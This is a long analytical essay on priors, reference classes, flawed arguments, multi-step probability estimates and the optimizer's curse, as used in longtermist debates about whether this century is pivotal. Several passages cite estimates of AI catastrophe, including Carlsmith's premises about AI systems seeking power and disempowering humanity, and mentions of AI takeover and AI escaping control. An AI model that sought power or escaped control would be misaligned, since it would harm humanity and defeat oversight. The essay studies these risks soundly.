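MacAskill agrees that our time is strange, but treats this as evidence to weigh against the prior. He says living on a single planet should cause a "major update" towards the hinge hypothesis, mainly because civilisation is so small compared with what it could become that any resources we have are an unusually large share of the total. He gives less weight to the danger of having only one planet, because the annual chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike is about one in a hundred million and a hostile superintelligence could follow people to a second planet.

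He finds the argument from rapid economic growth even more persuasive. If the world economy grew by even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce about 10^19 times today's world output, so growth at the present rate must be brief. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should therefore think there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. If that 10 percent is spread evenly over the hundred centuries, this century gets a 1 in 1,000 chance.

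### Ord's declining prior

The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies risks to humanity's survival, had replied to MacAskill's 2019 post that the prior should decline over time, because some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or one set of values takes permanent control, no later century can be decisive. Early centuries are therefore more likely to be decisive than late ones.

Ord illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each period, and you initially consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that it happens in the first period is then 1/2. After one uneventful period the probability for the next falls to 1/3, and after n to 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if none of them contained the decisive event, the chance that this century will is about 1 in 2,000.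 Ord prefers a variant that treats very high and very low chances as more likely than middling ones, which roughly halves the result.

He also thinks we should measure history in lives instead of years, because a century with more people has more opportunities for something decisive to happen. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Measured in lives, the coming century is about a twentieth as long as all of history so far, which raises the prior to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on the variant.

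MacAskill replied that the first person ever to live could use Laplace's rule to conclude that she had a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a world with exactly three people, the rule gives a total probability of only 3/4 that one of them is the most influential, though one of them must be. The answer also depends on whether we start counting at the first humans, the first mammals or the first computers.

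Ord answered that he meant the rule for events that prevent their own repetition, and wouldn't use it for superlatives such as strength when the population is known. He accepted another criticism, that Laplace's rule, counted in centuries, implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event, which he said "reflects poorly" on the rule. When a commenter suggested that 2,000 quiet centuries should make us favour priors on which such events are rare, Ord conceded that this might weaken or remove his result.

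The past supports neither a uniform prior nor Ord's prior very well. One commenter pointed out that a uniform prior would have given a very low probability to life reaching the Moon in humanity's first million years. Another replied that Ord's method would have led us to expect such events much sooner.

Ord's best objection is that MacAskill's prior implies too much. If humanity were about to die out, it would not be surprising if this century were among the most influential. So someone who is almost certain that this century isn't one of them must also be almost certain that we aren't facing extinction or permanent lock-in, unless nobody alive could do anything about either. It is hard to believe we could learn this just by counting future people.

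### Karnofsky's prior, and one for AI

Karnofsky argues that every view of humanity's long future is out of the ordinary, because settling the galaxy looks feasible and yet the galaxy looks empty. Our situation would be ordinary if the galaxy were already full of settlements and we knew from history books that we weren't among the first, or if space travel looked impossible. He thinks the best explanation for the empty galaxy is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that our species has already taken the least likely steps towards settling it.

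He lists many ways it could still fail to happen, from extinction to hidden aliens, and thinks that together they are more than 50 percent likely. He finds it "wild" to be nearly certain of failure, but also to think that people have a decent chance of success. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that something stops species from spreading and would probably stop us too.

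This is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that we are very early, but we can't tell from it whether the decisive century is this one or one 50,000 years from now. Karnofsky accounts for this in his prior. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, depending on when we start counting humans, so the prior that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million. But he thinks it reasonable to expect people to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years, or to give them a 10 percent chance of doing so within 10,000. Either assumption gives an average century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for the launch.

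By his calculation, this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate of 15 to 30 percent, and he accepts that he needs evidence to justify the difference.

Much of that evidence concerns AI, and for AI he uses a separate prior, taken from Open Philanthropy's report. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report, called his method "semi-informative priors". He imagines someone who went into isolation when people began trying to build AI and has since learned only how long they have been trying, how much money and effort they have put in, and that they haven't yet succeeded. The method extends Laplace's rule, which is often used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of times it has risen before.

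Davidson's main calculation counts efforts to build artificial general intelligence from 1956. By 2021, people had been trying for only 65 years, so the effort over the next few decades would be large compared with all the effort so far. His best guesses for the probability of success were 8 percent by 2036 (range 1 to 18), 13 percent by 2060 (3 to 25) and 20 percent by 2100 (5 to 35). Moving the start back 10,000 years changes the estimates less than one might expect, because researchers' time and computing power are still concentrated in the present.

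These figures were a starting point in 2021, not a current forecast, and they leave out almost everything people have learned from watching AI systems improve. In August 2025, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* cited a forecast from the site Metaculus that gave a 77 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, on one definition, by 2045. Davidson's prior also covers only the arrival of the technology, and someone could expect that next year while still doubting that it will settle the fate of the galaxy.

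### The choice of reference class

Everyone in this debate accepts Bayes' rule, and they largely agree that our time is early, crowded and fast-growing. They disagree mainly about which reference class to use.

| Reference class | Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred trillion people who will ever live | You are among the million most influential | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
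| People alive now or later, with a 10 percent chance that this generation is the last | You are among the million most influential | At least 1 in 77,000 | At most 8,600 |
| Centuries since our species appeared | The decisive event happens this century | 1 in 2,000 | 220 |
| Centuries in the next 100,000 years | People launch a galaxy-wide civilisation this century | 1 in 1,000 | 110 |
| Human lives so far | The decisive event happens this century | 1 in 20 | 2 |

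The priors in the table are far apart partly because they are for different claims. For example, a century could contain a decisive event that no donor could affect. MacAskill defends his prior by arguing that every possible population contains exactly one most influential person, so the frequency is known. He adds that a donor needs to know about her own influence. This is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about when she lives, but we know a good deal about when we live. MacAskill also agreed with Ord that if we are unsure how to set the prior, models that take account of our unusual position will far outweigh his.

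The gap narrows once people take that position into account. In 2019, MacAskill put his credence in the hinge hypothesis at 0.1 to 1 percent after considering how early we are, how fast the economy is growing and that we live on one planet, though he called the figure "very made-up". Karnofsky's prior, which rests on much the same facts, is 0.1 percent. They reached similar numbers before considering AI in any detail, although MacAskill updated from a minuscule prior and Karnofsky started with a higher one. The remaining difference between MacAskill's estimate and Karnofsky's 15 to 30 percent came from how much weight they gave the specific arguments about AI.

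### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill had another argument against the hinge hypothesis that didn't depend on a prior. He pointed out that an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery and had no idea how long humanity might last. That person would have done better to pass resources on to us than to try to help the distant future directly. Knowledge is still growing, so we should expect people after us to be better placed than we are to improve the distant future.

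Mogensen replied that this depends on a blurry line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping a religion's values as direct spending. Mogensen also noted that a donor has to compare spending now with investing now. If the good that people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the historical trend gives no reason to wait. A commenter on the 2019 post added that the best opportunities are often gone by the time later donors arrive. Founding a field such as AI safety does much more good per person than making an established field 1 percent larger.

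MacAskill has since moved a long way towards the view he criticised. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of thinking, one that expects broad trends to continue and doubts that we live at a special time, and another that tries to understand what is driving events. He thought the second had made better predictions about the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far stronger, and that the next five to ten years were special because investment in AI could grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once.

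His comparison is weak evidence on its own. He wished he had made it more formally, and he admitted that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, did not share many of his views. He recalled the successes after the fact, and none of them tested a prediction about the far future. AI progress is better evidence because it bears directly on whether a technology that could lock in values is close.

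In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This roughly means that he expects events this century to settle a third of the present uncertainty about how well the long-run future will go. He also thinks it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have effects expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. For example, AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, or rulers could become immortal. He no longer thinks that constant upheaval in the past is a good reason to expect more of it, and compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) likewise argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in.

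None of this strictly contradicts his earlier estimate of 0.1 to 1 percent, since a century could settle a great deal without giving any individual much influence. But it is hard to reconcile with treating this century as one of millions. No article title on *William MacAskill*, Forethought's list of his articles there up to June 2026, refers to the hinge of history, and he didn't withdraw the self-sampling prior in the interview. He seems to have changed his mind about the strength of the evidence.

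He still asks when altruists can do the most good, but over a much shorter period than in 2020, when he was considering whether to hold money back for two centuries. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), he and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition carries less risk of a few people seizing power. They also think researchers who can start immediately may do more good by preparing for 2027, while donors may do better to plan for 2035, which leaves more time to build organisations that can use the money.

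## Allowing for mistakes in the argument

MacAskill's suspicion of bad reasoning also applies to the reasoning behind his own tiny prior. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that he is right to set the prior at one in a million trillion, and you would set it at 1 in 1,000 if he is wrong. Your prior should then be about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred trillion times higher than his. Almost all of that 1 in 10,000 comes from the 10 percent chance that he is wrong.

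### The chance that an argument is unsound

This calculation uses a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that experts who calculate the probability of a disaster are really calculating how probable it is if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, or any other claim, and let A be the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

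P(X if not A) is the fallback, the probability you would give X if you learned that the argument was unsound.

Suppose someone argues that there is a 90 percent chance that this century will settle humanity's future. You think there is a 30 percent chance that the argument is sound, and if it is unsound, you would put the chance that this century will settle humanity's future at 1 percent. Your credence should be (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.01 × 0.7) = 0.277, or about 28 percent.

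Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. You also think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what they calculated.

Both conclusions are enormous, but allowing for mistakes made the first less probable and the second more probable. Doubt about an argument always moves your estimate towards the fallback probability. So the fact that people often reason badly is a reason to doubt an enormous conclusion only if the fallback probability is lower than the probability the argument gives.

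The blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes between confidence inside an argument and confidence outside it. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Your own confidence should be much lower, because programmers write bugs, and staff publish figures next to the wrong candidate, far more often than one time in a billion. This is true even though the model could just as easily be wrong in the other direction, because if the model is broken, you know nothing about the race and should put the incumbent's chances at about 50 percent.

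A lottery is different. If a billion people each hold one ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. Even if you were wrong about how the lottery works, you would have no more reason to think someone had rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so your estimate of his chance would still be one in a billion.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance were 10^4,478,296 to 1, and took these as the odds that God made it. The arithmetic may be right, but biologists don't think that cells arose by all their parts falling into place at once. If you are only 99 percent sure that an argument is sound, it can lower your credence by at most a factor of a hundred, however small the probability it gives.

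The formula doesn't determine how far to trust an argument, and a very low prior for the conclusion is a reason to trust the argument less. In the first example, anyone who gives the argument a 30 percent chance of being sound must give the conclusion at least a 27 percent chance of being true. Someone who insists that the conclusion has only a one in a million chance must give the argument at most about a 1 in 900,000 chance of being sound. Such strong distrust can be reasonable. If an accountant calculates that a corner shop earned more last year than the whole of France, the calculation is wrong, even though accountants are usually right. People who disagree about the prior for an enormous conclusion will therefore tend to disagree about how far to trust the arguments for it.

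### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and his colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started up, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The usual reply was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions, many of them more energetic, on the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying either.

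This reply had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the gap with three arguments. Any black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. If it lost its charge too, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to swallow the planet, or similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

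Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument is a backup in case the earlier ones fail. If the three were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But they rely on much of the same physics, so the chance is higher than that.

Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. A figure that low could only be the probability of disaster assuming the argument is correct, because careful people make mistakes far too often for anyone to be that sure that it is.

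Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Sometimes the underlying theory is at fault. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it.

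The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, also contained a mistake. Physicists had used an argument with around 30 steps to calculate that the chance of the collider producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been there to observe it.

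Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, not counting those who might have lived later. If the experiment's benefits justified an expected 1,000 deaths, a figure chosen for illustration, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought was generous to the argument. The probability of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

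They were right to ask for the fallback, but 0.15 percent is less demanding than they suggest. Most flaws in a safety argument don't mean that the danger is real. After correcting the Brookhaven argument, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. A single case can't establish how low the fallback should be. Neither can the Large Hadron Collider's safe operation since then, because we would almost certainly have survived a risk of one in a million too.

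Some people objected that this method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also acknowledged that their argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that we should raise it to one in a million. The combined estimate is about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

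### Arguments with many steps

An argument can also go wrong when someone estimates each of its steps and multiplies the estimates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each one a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
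| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

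The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith warned that this figure was unstable, since it ranged from about 1 to 40 percent depending on whether the inputs were optimistic or pessimistic. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work on a large scale, at human cost or less. This is a higher bar than changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They gave a 60 percent chance that people would invent the necessary algorithms, 16 percent that running the AI would cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker, and 60 percent that people would build good, cheap robots. Five more steps were that regulation, caution prompted by AI itself, war,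 pandemics and economic depression would not derail progress. The product of all ten probabilities was 0.4 percent.

They conceded that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their ten probabilities average about 58 percent. If each were 80 percent, the product would be 11 percent, or 27 times higher.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts this way of reasoning. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he discusses the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to pass and given him a 50 percent chance at each. By the time Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74 percent.

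Multiplying the chances of winning each stage can understate the chance of winning them all, as a simple model shows. Suppose a candidate must win six stages. There is a 10 percent chance that he is strong and will win each stage with a probability of 95 percent. Otherwise he is weak and will win each with a probability of 45 percent. Before the race starts, he has a 50 percent chance of winning any given stage, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. But his real chance of winning all six is 8 percent, because the stages are correlated. A candidate who wins the early ones is probably strong, and after four wins his chance of winning the last two is 68 percent.

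Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages succeeded. Yudkowsky argues that people find this hard, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for earlier successes, for example by assuming that a world on the way to such AI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's. But two of their steps depend heavily on how much computing power the AI needs. If the AI turns out to be cheap to run, it probably needs fairly little computing power, which also makes it easier to produce enough chips. Their estimate of 46 percent for producing enough chips and power is right only if they allowed fully for this.

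A product of probabilities is also too low when the conclusion could come true in other ways. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound for this reason and suggests adding a percentage point or two. The omitted routes can be more likely than the listed ones. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to get a 2.6 percent chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, replied that people could also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, and the blogger himself put the chance of that at 8 percent.

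Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step calculation gives a probability of 0.4 percent. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that the ten steps are the wrong way to divide up the question. You then need a fallback probability to use if they are. The judges of the contest they entered had credences ranging from about 10 to 45 percent, so take 10 percent. The formula for mistaken arguments gives (0.004 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2), or about 2.3 percent. With that fallback, you can stay below 1 percent only if you are at least 94 percent sure that the ten-step calculation is sound.

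Splitting a question into steps doesn't always favour the sceptic. Harms points out that surviving the next hundred years can also be split into stages. Giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving each year may sound cautious, but it implies a 63 percent chance of disaster over the century. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of a similar mistake, in which people inflate a probability by listing many separate ways for something to happen. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10 percent chance, give a 65 percent chance that at least one happens.

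Carlsmith's critics made this kind of complaint about his framing. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that he should have asked how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, instead of listing what must go wrong. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought the number much too low. Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem by rewriting the argument with three premises, and again as a list of ways to avoid disaster, and both versions gave about the same answer. He admitted that this was only a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

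Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still not a fallacy in itself. One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen people will one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had taken earlier steps into account and had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted more evidence about whether the method helps or misleads before anyone called it a trap. Asking what you would believe if the first half of the steps had already happened is a better test than counting them.

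### Thorstad's "nontrivial probability gambit"

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the inference that, since any argument might be mistaken, every enormous possibility deserves a substantial credence. He criticizes people who can't show that an implausible claim is probable, but who give it a "nontrivial" probability anyway and argue that the stakes are large enough to make up for the low probability.

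The main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, Parfit's idea that humanity will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. The value of preventing extinction depends heavily on this hypothesis. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent in every century, forever. Halving it for this century raises our chance of surviving the century from 90 to 95 percent. If humanity survives, it can expect to last about ten centuries in total, counting this one, so the expected gain is only about half a century. If the risk later falls to almost nothing, the same increase could add millions of centuries.

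Thorstad argued that the hypothesis was probably false and the arguments for it inconclusive. Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that these doubts aren't enough to make the expected stakes low. Even if you are 99 percent confident that little is at stake, a 1 percent chance of something vast can still dominate the expected value. Chappell based this partly on Ord and colleagues' warning that a tiny probability estimate may be smaller than the chance that the argument for it is flawed.

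Thorstad answers that anyone can invent enormous possibilities. On his "time of carols" hypothesis, everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give this a probability below 10^-100. There are countless specific claims about the distant future, and most of them must be very improbable because they can't all be true. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that matter most combine several such claims: the risk this century is 10 to 20 percent, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1 percent.

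In a comment on Thorstad's essay, Chappell said he had been explaining how expected value works and had meant 1 percent only as an illustration. He had already written that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think that is warranted. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols.

This is the best reply, and there are good reasons to agree with it. The time of carols is like a ticket in a vast lottery, where the probability we would fall back on if the argument were mistaken is already tiny, so allowing for a mistake doesn't raise it. The claims in the time of perils support one another, so it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Settling many distant planets, for instance, could both reduce the risk and keep it low. Most people also want humanity to survive and will work towards it, whereas nobody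 is working towards endless carols. A credence as low as 10^-15 would require great confidence that none of this matters.

But these are reasons to believe something about the future, which is what Thorstad was asking for. The mere possibility that he is mistaken isn't enough to show that the right probability is 1 percent rather than 1 in 100,000.

He also warns that the gambit weakens each time it is repeated. Suppose a project would do a billion times as much good as its rival if four doubtful and independent assumptions all held, and no good otherwise. Giving each assumption a 1 percent chance may seem modest, but the chance that all four hold is one in 100 million, so the project's expected value is only ten times its rival's.

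## Why very large estimates should be reduced

In Thorstad's example, a project would do a billion times as much good as its rival if the project's assumptions held. In practice, such a figure is an estimate. Donors tend to notice the projects with the highest estimates, and those estimates are usually too high, even when nobody is exaggerating.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a donor is choosing between two charities, either of which would save 100 lives with her money. Her estimates are unbiased, since each is equally likely to be 50 too high or 50 too low. Three times in four, at least one estimate will be 150. The rest of the time, both will be 50. If she always picks the charity with the higher estimate, that estimate will average (0.75 × 150) + (0.25 × 50) = 125, but she will save only 100 lives. With ten such charities, the highest estimate will average almost 150.

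*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. In one of its examples, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −1 and 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest averages about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

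The curse is weaker when some options are truly better than others. The chosen estimate is too high by 0.54 on average if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and by 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, but in 2007 Smith and Winkler traced those figures to an error in their simulation and corrected them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a person who relies on an inflated estimate may still be choosing well and only expecting too much. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the options come from the same pool, correcting the estimates lowers the high ones without changing how the options rank.

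Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects came from the same bell curve. Half were "speculative", with errors four times as large as the others'. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Donors who ignored the speculative charities and funded the one with the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as donors who funded the charity with the highest estimate overall. The simulation assumes that speculative charities vary no more in their true effects than the others. If they varied four times as much, their estimates would be as trustworthy as the others'.

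### Karnofsky's adjustment

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, and to give rough estimates less weight. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism". In 2011 the website BeerAdvocate did something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review scored 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88.

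Karnofsky used this example in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), which applies the same idea to charity. He was partly replying to people who said charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

In his model, the true values of the projects a donor could fund follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here 0 stands for an average project, not a useless one. Someone estimates that a project has a value of X, with an error that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possible true value v is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate X if v is correct:

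e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(X − v)²/(2s²))

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak. The peak is where v² + (X − v)²/s² is smallest, which happens when v = (X − v)/s². Solving for v gives:

adjusted value = X/(1 + s²)

Karnofsky then considers an estimate so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X. He represents this by setting s equal to X, so the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1).

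| Estimate X | Adjusted value if s = 1 | Adjusted value if s = √X | Adjusted value if s = X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the error stays at 1, the adjusted value is always half the estimate, so larger estimates still have larger adjusted values. If the error equals the estimate, the adjusted value rises to 0.5 and then falls, so an estimate of 100 has a lower adjusted value than an estimate of 1. The √X column marks the boundary between these patterns, because larger estimates get lower adjusted values only if the error grows faster than the square root of the estimate.

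Errors often grow with the size of the claim. People usually make rough estimates by multiplying several guesses together, and if one guess is ten times too high, so is the product. A fixed discount, such as multiplying every speculative estimate by 1 percent, doesn't solve this problem, because an estimate a thousand times larger than another will still be a thousand times larger after the discount.

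A large estimate needs less reduction when the evidence for it is better. Suppose a hundred people make equally rough estimates, and the average of those estimates is 10. The error of the average is a tenth that of a single estimate, so s falls from 10 to 1 and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 5. This holds only if the estimates are independent.

A similar reversal can occur when we judge people by their success. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model by Denrell and Liu (2012) in which the most successful people are not the most able. Extreme success tends to come in settings where early luck leads to further success, so it is better evidence about the setting than about the person.

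### Thin and fat tails

Karnofsky's result also depends on the shape of his prior. The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its average. A bell curve has thin tails, so extreme values practically never occur. Adult height roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has a fat tail, because a few people own many thousands of times as much as the average person.

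In Karnofsky's model, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is only about 1.65 times as probable if the true value is 10 as if it is 0. But the bell-curve prior makes a true value of 10 about 5 × 10^21 times less probable than 0, so the estimate has almost no effect.

This prior can override good evidence too. Suppose someone measures a project's value as 10,000 with an error of only 1 percent, so s is 100. The formula reduces the estimate to about 1. Anyone with such a precise measurement should conclude that the prior was wrong.

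Yudkowsky made a similar objection in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay. One of Karnofsky's charts showed an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, which the formula reduces to 5. But 5 is very unlikely according to both the prior and the estimate. If the model were correct, an estimate that high would occur less than once in a trillion tries. Yudkowsky thought that a person who saw one should admit to being confused instead of taking the midpoint between the prior and the estimate.

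The values of real charities seem to have a fatter tail than a bell curve. Under a bell curve, a charity would have only about one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the average. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones.

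An alternative model assumes that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and that estimates are wrong by some factor, such as ten times too high or too low. If the logarithms of the true values and of the errors are equally spread out, the adjustment halves the logarithm of the claim. A claim that a project is 100 times as good as a typical one shrinks to about 10 times, and a claim of 10,000 times shrinks to about 100. Larger claims shrink by larger factors but still end up higher than smaller ones. A larger claim would end up lower than a smaller one only if larger claims also tended to be wrong by larger factors.

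### Kaas's reply

Steven Kaas argued in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) that Karnofsky's model gives low values to efforts to prevent extinction only because its prior practically rules out high ones. His mathematical point is right, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity working on risks from AI, paid for the essay and stood to gain if donors agreed with it.

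Kaas offers a fat-tailed prior instead. Suppose every project saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and projects that save at least ten times as many are about 32 times rarer. Then one project in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Kaas supposes that the best international aid is estimated to save 1,000 lives per million dollars, and the best work against extinction 100,000.

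Even if only one project in a million would save 100,000 lives, a donor could quickly rule out most of the million because their aims are too modest. She also wouldn't have to be sure that she had found the right one, because a 1 percent chance of saving 100,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 1,000 for certain. Before she looks at any evidence, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100,000 lives has an expected value of 0.1 lives, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,000 has an expected value of 1. The larger claim therefore starts with a tenth of the smaller one's expected value, a gap that moderately good evidence could overcome.

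Karnofsky accepted that his model was a simplification, but he thought most fat-tailed priors would lead to the same broad conclusion. He thought the crucial question was whether the probability of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises. In Kaas's example, the probability falls 32-fold whenever X rises tenfold. If the error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted value therefore moves back towards the prior average of 30 lives as claims become more extreme. So huge, poorly supported claims can lose their force even if the prior has a fat tail. If the probability fell more slowly than X rose, the largest claims would dominate every decision, which is the problem in Pascal's mugging.

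Karnofsky also replied to Kaas that the possibility of a vast payoff neither disqualifies a giving opportunity nor shows that it is a good one. He said he had always agreed that his adjustment doesn't defeat the case for charities working against extinction in general. He thought it defeated the case for those that relied on the stakes alone, with no strong argument that they could make a difference.

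Kaas showed that the extreme results of the formula X/(X² + 1) come from an implausible prior. Karnofsky's advice doesn't depend on the formula, because a very rough estimate should change our views only a little under any prior in which the largest claims don't dominate. This conclusion is much weaker than the one the formula suggests, but more defensible.

### Where the prior comes from

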